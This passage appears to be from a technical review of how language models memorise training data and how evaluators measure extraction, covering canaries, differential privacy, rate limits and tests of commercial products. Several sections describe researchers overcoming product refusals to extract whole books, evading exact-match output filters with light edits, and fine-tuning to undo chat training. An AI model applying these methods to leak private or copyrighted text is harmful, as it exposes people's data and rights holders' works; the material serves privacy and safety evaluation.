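An attacker with the actual text before each address recovered 33.6% of the addresses in 256 attempts, more than twice as many as an attacker with only the name. A prefix test would overstate the risk from a stranger who knows a name, but it would be about right for a former colleague with old emails. The attack recovered noticeably fewer addresses when the researchers replaced the other people's real names and domains with invented ones.

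The many-attempts figures combine different prompts as well as repeated sampling, so an evaluator who repeats one prompt 256 times may get a lower extraction rate than an attacker who tries several wordings.

### Whether the attacker can check a guess

An attacker who collects 256 outputs still has to find the correct address among them. Nakka and colleagues point out that their attacker would have to rank the candidates or check them by hand, for example by emailing each address. Successful checks can also improve the attack. In another experiment, they added each round's correct addresses to the attacker's examples and used them to retrain a learned prompt, which requires access to the model's weights. Over ten rounds, average recovery rose from 4–7% to 8–11%, depending on the wording of the prompt.

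Some systems allow only a few guesses. *Spore* (2026), which studies attacks on the stored memory of AI agents, treats this limit as separate from the limit on queries. The attacker may send the model many queries, but must narrow the answer down to a few candidates before the system blocks further guesses.

Suppose a model that has memorised somebody's PIN gives the right number 1% of the time and three wrong ones 20%, 10% and 5% of the time. An attacker who queries the model 300 times has a 95% chance of seeing the right PIN at least once. But if the bank locks the account after three guesses, an attacker who tries the three most frequent answers will almost certainly fail. More queries would not help, because the wrong answers would still be more common. When guesses are limited, the evaluator should therefore check both how probable the secret is and how it ranks against the alternatives.

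Long passages of prose are hard to check in a different way, because someone without a copy of the book has little hope of picking out the true continuation. If its generation probability is 10⁻⁵, it appears about once in 100,000 outputs, among many others that may read just as well. A budget of 100,000 attempts is therefore more suitable for a phone number that the attacker can ring than for a page of a novel. An attacker who takes the top continuation from a beam search doesn't have to choose among outputs, so the 13.6% in the last row of the *Da Vinci Code* table may be a better guide to what a reader without the book could recover.

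### Whether a rate limit makes a model safe

Hayes and colleagues suggest that a developer could cap the number of attempts an attacker can make by limiting how fast customers can query the model. However, *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) argues that commercial limits are too high to matter. In September 2024, OpenAI's $5 tier allowed 500 queries a minute to GPT-4 and 3,500 to GPT-3.5, which is about 5 million a day.

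Current limits can be just as high. In one of its tables, Anthropic lists a maximum of 4,000 requests a minute for Claude Opus 5.5, enough for 100,000 attempts in 25 minutes. For Claude Fable 5.x, a limit of 100,000 output tokens a minute would allow 2,000 passages of 50 tokens each minute, so 100,000 attempts would take 50 minutes. An Anthropic table from October 2025 lists a limit of only 50 requests a minute for most models. But according to Anthropic's *Message batches*, customers can submit up to 100,000 requests in one batch, and most batches finish within an hour.

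Even a strict limit is weaker against several accounts. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* explains that the limits apply to each organisation. Adding users to one organisation therefore gains an attacker nothing, but 100 separate organisations would have 100 times the budget unless the provider noticed that they were working together. The next table gives the time needed for a 95% chance of extracting one passage. It assumes ordinary requests at 50 a minute per account, and 1,000 attempts a second for an attacker who runs published weights on their own hardware:

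| Generation probability | Attempts | One account | 100 accounts | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 1 hour | 36 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 days | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 6 weeks | 10 hours | 50 minutes |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 114 years | 14 months | 5 weeks |

A strict limit gives real protection to passages near the bottom of the table, at least against someone using a single account, but it barely delays the extraction of those near the top, which are the most likely to leak.

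Extractable text falls more slowly than the number of attempts. On the Enron emails, the extraction rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts until it reached its ceiling. For *The Da Vinci Code*, going from 100,000 attempts to the 3 × 10²¹ needed to extract everything memorised raises verbatim coverage by 56 percentage points, an average of about 3.4 points for each tenfold increase. If the rise were even, limiting an attacker to a tenth as many attempts would protect only about another 3.4% of the book.

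Attackers can also spread their attempts over different prompts and models. More and colleagues tested 100,000 training sequences on Pythia models and counted a sequence as extracted if any of several prompts or model versions produced it. Small changes to the prompt raised the total by over 20%, using several versions of a model raised it by up to half, and doing both could double it. Some sequences came out only with a shorter prompt, a smaller model or an earlier version, although these usually yield fewer sequences. A developer who tests only the newest model may therefore underestimate what an attacker can get if older versions trained on the same data are still available. An evaluator who combines results should also run the same prompts and versions on text the models weren't trained on, since more attempts produce more chance matches.

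Once a developer has published the weights, it can no longer enforce a rate limit. An attacker can sample as fast as their hardware allows, run a beam search instead of sampling, or score a list of possible answers directly. An evaluator should therefore assume far more attempts than for a hosted product and report beam search results alongside sampling results.

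## Short secrets, planted test strings and differential privacy

A phone number is only a few tokens long, yet leaking one can harm its owner. The 50-token test can miss such a leak if the model gets the surrounding words wrong. An evaluator can test the number alone, but then has to allow for lucky guesses, because area codes are common knowledge and a work email address often follows from a person's name and employer.

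The chance of a lucky guess is easy to calculate if the evaluator invents the secret. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) proposed planting random strings, called canaries, in the training data. The evaluator chooses a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, picks the digits at random and inserts the sentence a set number of times. After training the model as usual, the evaluator checks whether it assigns those digits a higher probability than all other possible nine-digit strings. Nothing else in the data could have helped the model predict the planted digits, so a clearly higher probability is evidence of memorisation.

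### Ranking the planted string

The evaluator scores every string that fits the format and ranks them all from most to least probable. The canary's exposure is:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

There are a billion nine-digit strings, so exposure can be at most log₂(10⁹), or about 29.9 bits:

| Rank of the canary | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
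| 1 million | 10.0 |
| 500 million | 1.0 |

A canary that was not in the training data is equally likely to take any rank, so half of all such canaries score below 1, and only about one in 1,000 scores 10 or more. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker working down the ranking would need.

Even a canary with the maximum exposure may not appear in the model's output. Carlini and colleagues planted the number 281265017 in a small collection of financial news. The trained model ranked it first, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, 281265117. Greedy decoding would not have produced it, because the model's most probable first digit was 0. But a search that always extended the most probable partial number found a nine-digit canary in about 100,000 queries, instead of the billion needed to try every number.

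Longer secrets have too many alternatives to score them all. For 16-digit card numbers, the researchers estimated that ranking every possible number would take 4,100 years on one graphics processor. They instead scored a sample of alternatives, fitted a curve to the scores and used it to estimate how many alternatives would score better than the true number.

They tried this on real secrets by training separate models on the emails of Enron employees who had sent card or social security numbers. They extracted three of the ten secrets they tested, including a social security number with an estimated exposure of 32, but failed to extract a card number with an exposure of 36. The maximum exposure is about 30 for a nine-digit social security number and 53 for a 16-digit card number, so the card number was still far from the top of its ranking. An exposure figure is therefore hard to interpret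 unless the evaluator also gives the maximum.

Carlini and colleagues also tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. It had been trained on the emails of millions of users, so a leak could have revealed private correspondence. The canaries were phrases of five or seven random words, and the test assumed an attacker knew the first two and the last two. The researchers inserted each one between one and 10,000 times in a training run of a billion sequences. The rarest canaries showed no sign of memorisation, and even 10,000 copies raised exposure only to about 10, which the researchers considered far too low for extraction.

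An exposure of 10 is more reassuring when the canary's format allows more possible phrases. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a canary with three unknown words has 8 trillion possible phrases, and nearly 8 billion of them would still rank above it. If only one word were unknown, about 20 would.

### Why a low score can mislead

Canary results also depend on where and how the evaluator plants the strings. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, measured this by fine-tuning models on data that included four-digit codes, for which the maximum exposure is 13.3. In one experiment they trained GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by topic. The learning rate in the table is the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model:

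| How the canaries appeared in training | Median exposure |
|---|---|
| 4 copies, all canaries repeated equally often | 3.4 |
| 4 copies, alongside canaries repeated more often | 13.3 |
| 8 copies in the first fifth of training, constant learning rate | 3.7 |
| 8 copies in the last fifth, constant learning rate | 13.3 |
| 8 copies in the first fifth, falling learning rate | 8.8 |
| 8 copies in the last fifth, falling learning rate | 1.3 |
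| 16 copies, code only in the answer | 13.3 |
| 64 copies, code in both the prompt and the answer | below 1.2 |

The last two rows have the clearest practical consequence. When the prompt already contained the code, the model learned to copy it from there and barely associated it with the customer, but when the code appeared only in the answer, the model had to memorise it. A developer who plants canaries with the secret in the prompt, but whose real data contain secrets only in the answer, could wrongly conclude that the model hasn't memorised them. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend varying the context, timing and mix of canaries before drawing conclusions about other records.

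Random digits also look unlike most personal information. The experiments in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) used secrets written by the original model, so that they resembled ordinary text, and excluded any that already occurred in the fine-tuning data. The paper also reported the probability that the original model assigned to each secret. Without that figure, an easily guessed secret could be mistaken for a memorised one.

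A canary test requires the developer to alter the training data, and it does not directly measure the risk to real records. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, propose scoring every real record during training instead. Their score measures how unusual a record's effect on the model is compared with other records' effects, and they prove that a record's total score over training limits how much the finished model can reveal about whether that record was in the data. The practical version is an approximation because it compares each record only with others in the same batch. It could help a developer choose which records to test, but it does not show what an attacker could recover.

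### Repetition as a controlled experiment

Models memorise repeated text more readily, but repeated text in ordinary training data also tends to be formulaic, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from repetition itself. *Hubble* separates repetition from formulaic wording by assigning the number of copies at random, so differences between the groups are effects of repetition. It inserted book passages, biographies, chats and benchmark questions 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times each into the data for training a model from scratch, after removing existing matches so that the counts would be accurate. The items with zero copies serve as controls.

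The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The same number of copies produced less memorisation in the larger training set, so no fixed number of copies is safe or dangerous. The results also depended on how memorisation was measured. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies noticeably raised the probability the model assigned to the text, but exact reproduction began to rise only at 16 copies. On three of the benchmarks, a single copy of a question improved the models' answers.

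The biographies are the closest match to the phone-number problem. Each one listed details such as a birthplace, a university, an email address and a long random identifier. At 16 copies, an attacker who had the preceding text could recover the next detail from the same 8-billion-parameter model almost every time. An attacker who had only the name did much worse, and the result varied with the kind of detail. Every attack readily extracted email addresses. An attacker could extract the random identifier by supplying the rest of the biography, but when given only the name, the models produced a generic statement instead. The same attack can therefore extract one detail from a document and miss another that the model has also memorised.

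The researchers also trained models on reworded versions of the biographies, so that no single wording recurred. Attackers who knew only a person's name recovered details from the 8-billion-parameter model more accurately when it had been trained on these versions than when it had been trained on exact copies. Removing exact duplicates would not have prevented this, and a test for the original wording could have missed it.

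Two of the findings seem to conflict with those of Schwarzschild and colleagues. *Hubble* found little interference between different kinds of inserted text, whereas the OpenAI study found that canaries strongly affected one another. But *Hubble* compared books with biographies and benchmark questions, and its insertions made up less than 0.1% of the training tokens. The OpenAI canaries all shared a format and made up a much larger share of a small fine-tuning set.

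Studies also conflict on when in training text is most likely to be memorised. In *Hubble*, text inserted only in the first quarter of training was forgotten by the end, and text inserted in the last quarter was memorised most, even though the learning rate was falling. Schwarzschild and colleagues also used a falling rate but found the opposite. The difference may arise because *Hubble*'s learning rate never fell below a tenth of its peak, so late text could still change the model considerably. A developer cannot assume that either result applies to its own training run.

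### What an attacker knows about a patient

An attacker's knowledge matters especially for health records, because a stranger, a relative and a billing clerk know very different things about a patient. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) graded attackers by their knowledge of the patient. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients, each with at least one sensitive diagnosis such as HIV, depression or an abortion. They then gave the model some facts about a patient, had it write a clinical note and used another model to judge whether the note disclosed a diagnosis.

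They scored the results by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the diagnosis ranks above one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They also ran the test on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data:

| What the attacker knows | AUROC, patients in the training data | Gain over patients not in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children | 0.528 | 0.000 |
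| The same facts and the patient's name | 0.568 | 0.020 |
| The same facts, the name and some medications | 0.593 | 0.024 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, provider and practice | 0.739 | 0.223 |

The figures are averages over six diagnoses. The jump in the last row is worrying because an appointment reminder may contain most of those details. With those details, AUROC reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. These scores cover only the notes that mentioned the diagnosis. For these two diagnoses, that was about a third of the notes on average across all levels of knowledge.

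When the model did disclose an abortion, it was right 98% of the time, but about half the patients in that test had had one, compared with about 8% of patients in the training data. With the same error rates, a disclosure about a patient drawn at random from the training data would be right about 80% of the time.

Counting copied text would have given a different impression of the harm. With the appointment details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's records, but 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have. An exact-match test counts that text as a leak and misses a diagnosis disclosed in different words.

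Other health models train on sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results instead of written notes. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) compared attackers of one such model who knew only the patient's age with attackers who knew the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the record. AUROC for substance abuse rose from 0.62 with age alone to 0.75 with 50 codes. This rise could reflect ordinary medical inference, since more codes also give more clues. To check, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed only the patient's age in the prompt. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model may be recalling one person, although some conditions do become more or less common with age.

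Canaries avoid this ambiguity. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's coded record, for 228,508 patients. A model can link a patient's history to the right label only by memorising it. AUROC was 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for others, so the model had memorised a little about the group but could rarely identify an individual's label with confidence. A model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 1.000, which confirms that the test can detect strong memorisation and makes the main model's low score informative.

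Stibbe and colleagues found no leak of real diagnoses either. They prompted the model with just enough of each record to identify the patient. All the patients had a depression diagnosis, and the model generated one in 16.4% of continuations for patients in the training data and 16.8% for the others. The model had only about 50 million parameters, far fewer than the one Ronaghi and colleagues tested. Doctors also tend to copy text from one written note to the next, which repeats the same facts about a patient many times.

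### A mathematical limit on one record's influence

All these tests look for leaks in a finished model. Differential privacy instead limits in advance how much any one record can affect the model. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models:

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

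For example, the set S could be all the models that complete "My phone number is" with a particular number. Training involves chance, so each dataset has some probability of producing such a model. Under differential privacy, adding one record that contains the number can raise that probability by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance, δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

To achieve this, the training software calculates at each step how each record would change the model, and scales down any change above a fixed size. It then adds the changes together and adds random noise, which hides any one record's contribution.

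A differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record, which researchers call the protected unit. For *VaultGemma*, a model with 1 billion parameters, Google set ε at no more than 2 and δ at no more than 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a fact about a person. A sequence may contain several short documents or part of a long one. A phone number that appears in five sequences is therefore spread across five protected units.

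Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly. Removing five sequences is like removing one sequence five times, and each removal can change the probability by a factor of e². The five factors multiply to e¹⁰, so ε is 10. To see what this means for a secret, suppose a model that never saw a random nine-digit number has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing it in one attempt:

| Sequences containing the number | ε | Largest increase, e^ε | Upper limit on the chance of producing it |
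|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times | 7.5 in a billion |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 times | 1 in 45,000 |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million times | 1 in 820 |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million times | 49% |

The last column also allows for the growth of δ. Seven copies is realistic because Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. Someone whose number appears on 50 web pages gets no meaningful guarantee.

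These figures are upper limits, and actual leakage can be far lower. When Carlini and colleagues trained a small model with one canary, the canary's estimated exposure was 31 without differential privacy and 2.8 with an ε of a billion, which guarantees nothing. A tiny amount of noise, combined with the cap on each record's effect, had prevented extraction. A model with a weak guarantee may therefore not leak, but the developer still has to test it to find out.

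Differential privacy also makes a model less capable. *VaultGemma* scored 11.2% on a trivia test, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

### Zero matches, then 7.6%

Google had found no matches in about a million samples of *VaultGemma*'s training data. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, then tested the model on text that it was much more likely to have memorised. They used 14,460 sequences that each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. They excluded prefixes with more than one continuation and suffixes that merely repeated themselves. With 50-token prefixes and suffixes, the results were:

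| Model | Exact match, greedy decoding | Within 10% edit distance, greedy decoding | Exact match in any of five sampled attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |

The 7.6% may include predictable text as well as memorised text, because Diwan and colleagues had no matched controls. They also could not confirm whether, or how often, the sequences appeared in *VaultGemma*'s training data. But at least one match is hard to explain as a guess, because the model was given the first half of a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that looks random, and produced the second half exactly.

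The comparison with Gemma 2 does not isolate the effect of differential privacy either. *VaultGemma*'s exact-match rate was 30% lower, but Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters, and larger models generally memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is the same size as *VaultGemma*, but Meta trained it on different data.

Diwan and colleagues also prompted *VaultGemma* 200 times with phrases such as "You can call Mark at". They could match details in two outputs to real people, which they describe as suggestive but not as calibrated evidence of memorisation. The 200 runs used only 60 different prompts, made by combining six phrases with ten first names. Repeating a prompt added no information because they used greedy decoding.

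Both results are consistent with the mathematical guarantee, which is strong for a sequence that occurs once and weakens with each additional copy. They are also consistent with each other, because Diwan and colleagues chose passages that recur, while the other test used a broad sample, in which most passages occur rarely.

But the two results are consistent only if such passages were very rare in Google's sample. If the million had included 40 of them, a match rate of 7.6% would have given Google about a 95% chance of at least one match. Google could check this by reporting a separate rate for each level of repetition.

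## Testing the weights, the chat model or the deployed product

A developer turns a language model into a product in stages, and can test for memorisation at each one. The first stage is the base model, which is trained only to continue text. Further training on conversations and human feedback produces a chat model, which answers questions and refuses some requests. The product is the chat model plus added parts such as hidden instructions, filters that check its output and limits on how often customers can query it. Most of the tests described so far used base models, which most people never use directly.

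A low result means something different at each stage:

| What the evaluator tests | What a low result shows | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Little of the sampled text comes out with the prompts and number of attempts used | Other prompts, and text that the developer adds in chat training |
| Chat model | The model rarely recites training text when somebody asks in the ways tested | Whether the text is still in the weights, and whether other prompts or further training would bring it out |
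| Product | This version of the system withstood these attempts | What the model would output without the safeguards, and how later versions behave |

The usual prefix test works poorly on chat models. Given the first half of a paragraph, a base model writes the second half, but a chat model may respond with a comment on the paragraph or a question about what the user wants. Ahmed and colleagues point out that chat models still memorise training data, but that this test rarely extracts it. An evaluator who has the weights can instead calculate the probability that the model assigns to the true suffix. Satvaty and colleagues used this method on three open models trained to follow instructions and found that many passages remained extractable.

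Chat training also uses text that the base model never saw, so testing the base model cannot show whether the chat model memorised it. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) had open chat models write freely, then searched the chat training data for the example closest in meaning to each output. It estimates that comparing wording alone would undercount this kind of memorisation at least tenfold. Similar meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation than copied wording, since two answers to the same common question will resemble each other anyway. But a developer that trains its chat model on customers' conversations has good reason to test the finished weights as well as the base model.

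### Four products and thirteen books

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested complete products that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They tried to extract eleven books that are in copyright in the United States and two that are not, choosing mainly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily.

The researchers worked in two phases. In the first, they gave the product part of the book's opening, typically from the first sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. They moved to the second phase only if the reply reproduced at least 60% of the withheld text in one unbroken run. They then repeatedly asked the product to continue, without supplying any more of the book, until it refused, its output marked the end of the book, or they reached a limit on the number of requests. Gemini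 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, but the researchers overcame the refusals.

The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* use nv-recall, which counts only long, near-verbatim passages:

| Product | nv-recall | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost of the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
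| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

This book was one of the extreme cases. Most runs recovered 10% of a book or less, and the first phase failed on all four products for *The Duchess War*, a romance novel. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced came to about 3,700 words. As expected, the first phase failed on every product for a control novel published on July 31, 2025, after training had ended for all four models.

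GPT-4.1's low score is poor evidence that the model had memorised little. The 4.0% amounts to about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which the product refused to continue. In a more intensive experiment, the researchers supplied the first sentence of every chapter of each book and extracted more text from GPT-4.1. The model had therefore memorised text beyond the point where the product stopped in the main test.

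Ahmed and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the products. They tuned the settings separately for each product to extract more text, and mostly reported the best single run for each book. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing just two settings could alter the result considerably. Claude's 95.8% therefore does not show that Anthropic's model had memorised more than OpenAI's. A fair ranking would need a much larger study that tested every product under the same conditions.

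The researchers told the four companies about the problem in September 2025 and found in December that their procedure still worked on some of the products. The companies have since replaced all four models, and the results do not apply to the new ones. Product tests go out of date quickly because a company can change its filters or hidden instructions at any time. A given model's weights stay the same, so a test of them remains valid for as long as anyone uses that model.

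### Filters on the output

An output filter compares the model's output with a store of known text and blocks the reply if it finds a match. The simplest kind looks for exact copies, such as any run of 50 tokens that also appears in the store. Suppose a model reproduces a 1,000-token page but gets every fiftieth token wrong. The copy is 98% accurate, but its longest exact run is only 49 tokens, so the filter lets the whole page through.

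Models produce such near-copies without an attacker's help. A filter that blocked exact 50-token copies would have missed nearly all of the 1,606 *Gatsby* passages that counted as extracted from Llama 2 70B only when the test allowed five edits.

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) documents the same weakness in a commercial product, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot. Copilot had a filter that appeared to block exact copies of existing code, but superficial changes of style got memorised code past it. Copilot sometimes output altered copies even when the researchers had not asked for changes. GitHub may have improved the filter since then, but any filter that requires an exact match has this weakness.

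A filter can catch lightly edited copies, but it then blocks more legitimate text, such as quotations and standard contract terms. It can only catch copies of text in its store, so a filter built from published books will not stop a model from reproducing somebody's private email.

Filters can also distort a test. When Gemini's filter detects a recited passage, the service returns an empty reply with a notice. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports such notices for *Sapiens*, *Twilight*, *The Da Vinci Code* and other books, and reports that the filter lowered some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores. An evaluator who records an empty reply as "nothing extracted" will underestimate what the model has memorised. The filter is also not reliable protection, since Ahmed and colleagues encountered it and still recovered most of *Harry Potter* from the same model.

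A developer can separate what the model recites from what the filter blocks by saving each reply before and after filtering. In an invented example, the model recites 500 of the tested passages and the filter blocks 480, so the product outputs 20. The other 480 passages are still in the weights, and anyone who ran the model without the filter could extract them.

### When the weights are public

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that a developer can distribute filters with a model's weights, but people who download the weights can trivially disable them. Rate limits no longer apply, and the developer cannot monitor what users do. Refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the model's own behaviour, but further training can remove them. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned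 thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts itself, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If somebody discovers that a published model recites a patient's medical record, the developer can release a corrected version. But copies already downloaded will still contain the record, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can recall them.

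A low score from a filtered chat product is very weak evidence about the risk of an open-weight release. The developer should test every version of the weights it plans to publish, with the filters off and a suitably large query budget. Casper and colleagues also call for tests in which the evaluator tampers with the model, for instance by fine-tuning it. They suggest releasing models in stages, so that a developer can offer limited access and watch for problems before publishing the weights.

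Publishing the weights may also increase the developer's legal risk. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain that if a model counts in law as containing a copy of a book, each download of its weights makes another copy, even if the model never outputs any of the text.

### Fine-tuning after release

Customers can fine-tune some models whose weights are private, because some companies offer fine-tuning of hosted models as a paid service. Cooper describes a 2024 experiment in which the researcher Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT this way and extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. The fine-tuning was meant to weaken the model's chat training so that it would output articles it had already memorised. The test counted only matches of at least 50 tokens.

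Liu and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on 81 books by 47 authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o received a summary of each excerpt and wrote prose that followed the plot but never matched a book for more than 26 words in a row. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on novels by Haruki Murakami. The models began to reproduce passages from books by other authors, in unbroken runs of up to about 460 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, had a similar effect in a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*. A customer who fine-tunes a model only to improve its fiction could therefore accidentally cause it to reproduce memorised text.

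The study's coverage figures count five-word matches, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect. After fine-tuning on a different author, average coverage was 48.5%, but only 5.6% of the covered words, or about 2.7% of a typical book, were in runs of more than 50 words. Some cases were extreme, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where runs of more than 50 words from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of the book.

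Liu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of an excerpt's longest match and how much of the excerpt's wording appeared in its summary, so the summaries are unlikely to have supplied these long runs. The short matches are still doubtful evidence of memorisation, because average coverage was 11.1% even when the researchers compared books with output that the models had written for unrelated books. This comparison may understate the number of false matches, because the models wrote that output from summaries of different books.

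Llama 3.1 405B allows a comparison between stages, because Meta published both the base model and the chat model:

| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Base model | As high as 92.0% |
| Chat model | 10.5–24.5% |
| Chat model fine-tuned on Murakami | 49.7–80.3% |

The longest run from the base model was 2,680 words, far too long to be a coincidence. The chat model's lowest score was about what would be expected by chance, based on the comparison with unrelated books. An evaluator who tested only the chat model could have concluded that Meta's model had memorised very little. Some of the increase after fine-tuning may not be recovered memory. Cooper suggests that training on real novels may make a model better at turning a summary into literary prose, which would produce more short matches.

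Few people would use this method to copy a book, because the attacker needs the original to write the summaries and, Cooper estimates, generating the GPT-4o outputs cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 a book. The experiment matters more as evidence that chat training can suppress memorised text without removing it. A developer that plans to offer fine-tuning should therefore fine-tune a copy of the model before release and test the copy too, with unseen books as controls.

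### Whether a hosted product needs a base-model test

Even a company that never intends to publish its weights has reason to test the base model as well as the product. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that how much a model memorises depends on choices made in training. A developer that finds a problem in the base model early enough can remove the text or its duplicates from the data and train again. If the developer finds the problem only in the finished product, adding another filter will be much cheaper than retraining, but it will leave the text in the weights.

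Safeguards can also change or fail after release. The company might relax a filter that annoys customers or begin to offer fine-tuning, or someone might steal the weights. A test of the base model gives some indication of the risk in all these situations, while a test of the original product gives almost none because the safeguards it included no longer apply.

Base-model testing also has a practical advantage. An evaluator with the weights can calculate the chance of extracting a passage in any number of attempts, whereas the result of a product test depends on which attacks the evaluator tries. GPT-4.1's score, for example, depended on whether the researchers started from the beginning of the book or from every chapter.

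The main objection to testing the base model is that it overstates what users will encounter. The evaluator gives the exact words that precede a passage to a model that customers can't use, with no filter applied. OpenAI said in an October 2026 court filing that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). In the same litigation, the law professor Matthew Sag makes a related argument about copyright, that courts should look at a model's outputs "under realistic conditions" to judge how far it transforms its training data (*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, 2026). Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward, although they consider this unsatisfying as policy.

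The objection is a good reason not to present a base-model result as a forecast of what customers will see, but it gives little reason to skip the test. Most of the people in those 20 million chats were probably not trying to extract anything, so the count is weak evidence of what someone who is trying could extract. For personal data, one determined attacker may do more harm than millions of ordinary users.

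A deployed product may reproduce almost no sensitive or protected text either because its base model reproduces little of it or because refusals and filters block it. A developer can tell which by testing the base model as well as the product. If the base model reproduces little of the text, a failed filter would expose little of it. Otherwise, the developer needs to test the refusals and filters against determined attackers, and test them again whenever it changes them.

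## Reproduction in ordinary use

Most of the tests described so far are designed to make a model reproduce its training text. Most users instead ask for things like a tutorial, a letter or a news summary, and they may not notice if the reply contains a copied paragraph. Propensity is how often a model reproduces training text when nobody is trying to make it do so, and it can be far lower than the extraction rate.

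### From no prompt to a training prefix

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* measures both on the same models, using a procedure called PropMe. The researchers tested three open base models. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma after further training, mostly on Danish. OLMo 3 32B, from a different developer, was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, mostly web pages. The training data for all three is public, so the researchers could search it in full for any text the models produced. They checked DFM Decoder against its English and Danish data separately, which makes four pairs of model and data.

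They started each model in five ways, from no prompt at all to the first 50 tokens of a training document. The everyday sentences in between came from a collection written by volunteers. The researchers discarded any sentence that already appeared in the training data, which for OLMo 3 meant 41% of the English ones. Another set of sentences came from sources the model had not seen but that resembled its training data. The table gives the share of outputs, each up to 256 tokens long, that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from anywhere in the training data:

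| What the model received | Comma, English data | DFM Decoder, English data | DFM Decoder, Danish data | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| An everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| A sentence resembling the training data | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
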